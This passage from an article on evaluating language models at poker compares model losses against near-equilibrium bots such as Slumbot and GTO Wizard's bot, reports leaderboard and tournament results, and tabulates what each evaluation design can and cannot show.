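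PokerSkill's hand-written rules also lost 13.2 BB/100 when a program took the first suggested action, without any language model. Slumbot, which won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018, lost 19.4 BB/100 to GTO Wizard's bot over 150,000 hands in 2022. The best language models now lose about as much as Slumbot did, or slightly less, but they might still lose to Slumbot in a direct match.

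According to GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard*, no major language model had beaten the bot as of June 2026. The leaderboard has a column for the version of the bot that each agent played. Evaluators need this because the company plans to keep improving the bot, and a model's loss could grow just because its opponent got better.

Game Arena has also tested newer models. In results that Plomecka and colleagues published later in 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol won 59% of its poker matches against Claude Opus 5, with a margin of about 7 percentage points. This result doesn't show whether either model would lose less to a near-equilibrium bot than GPT-5.5 did.

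The ranking of models may also change with the format. Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, another no-limit hold'em benchmark, reports that no single model dominated, whereas GPT-5.2 beat every opponent in Game Arena's two-player tournament.

### What each design can show

| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament between language models | Which model wins most from this pool, and which styles of play do well in it | Strength against sound play, or the source of a high total unless the results include chips won per pairing |
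| Matches against a near-equilibrium bot | How much a model loses through costly mistakes, and a minimum for its exploitability | Whether the model can exploit weak players, or how much an adaptive opponent could win from it |
| 100 games against each trained bot | Large differences, such as the heavy losses of small models | The order of models with similar results, or strength in general if the bots are weak |
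| Language model with solver tools | Whether the model can learn to call a solver and follow its advice | How well the model plays by itself, or what it adds to the solver unless the solver also plays alone |
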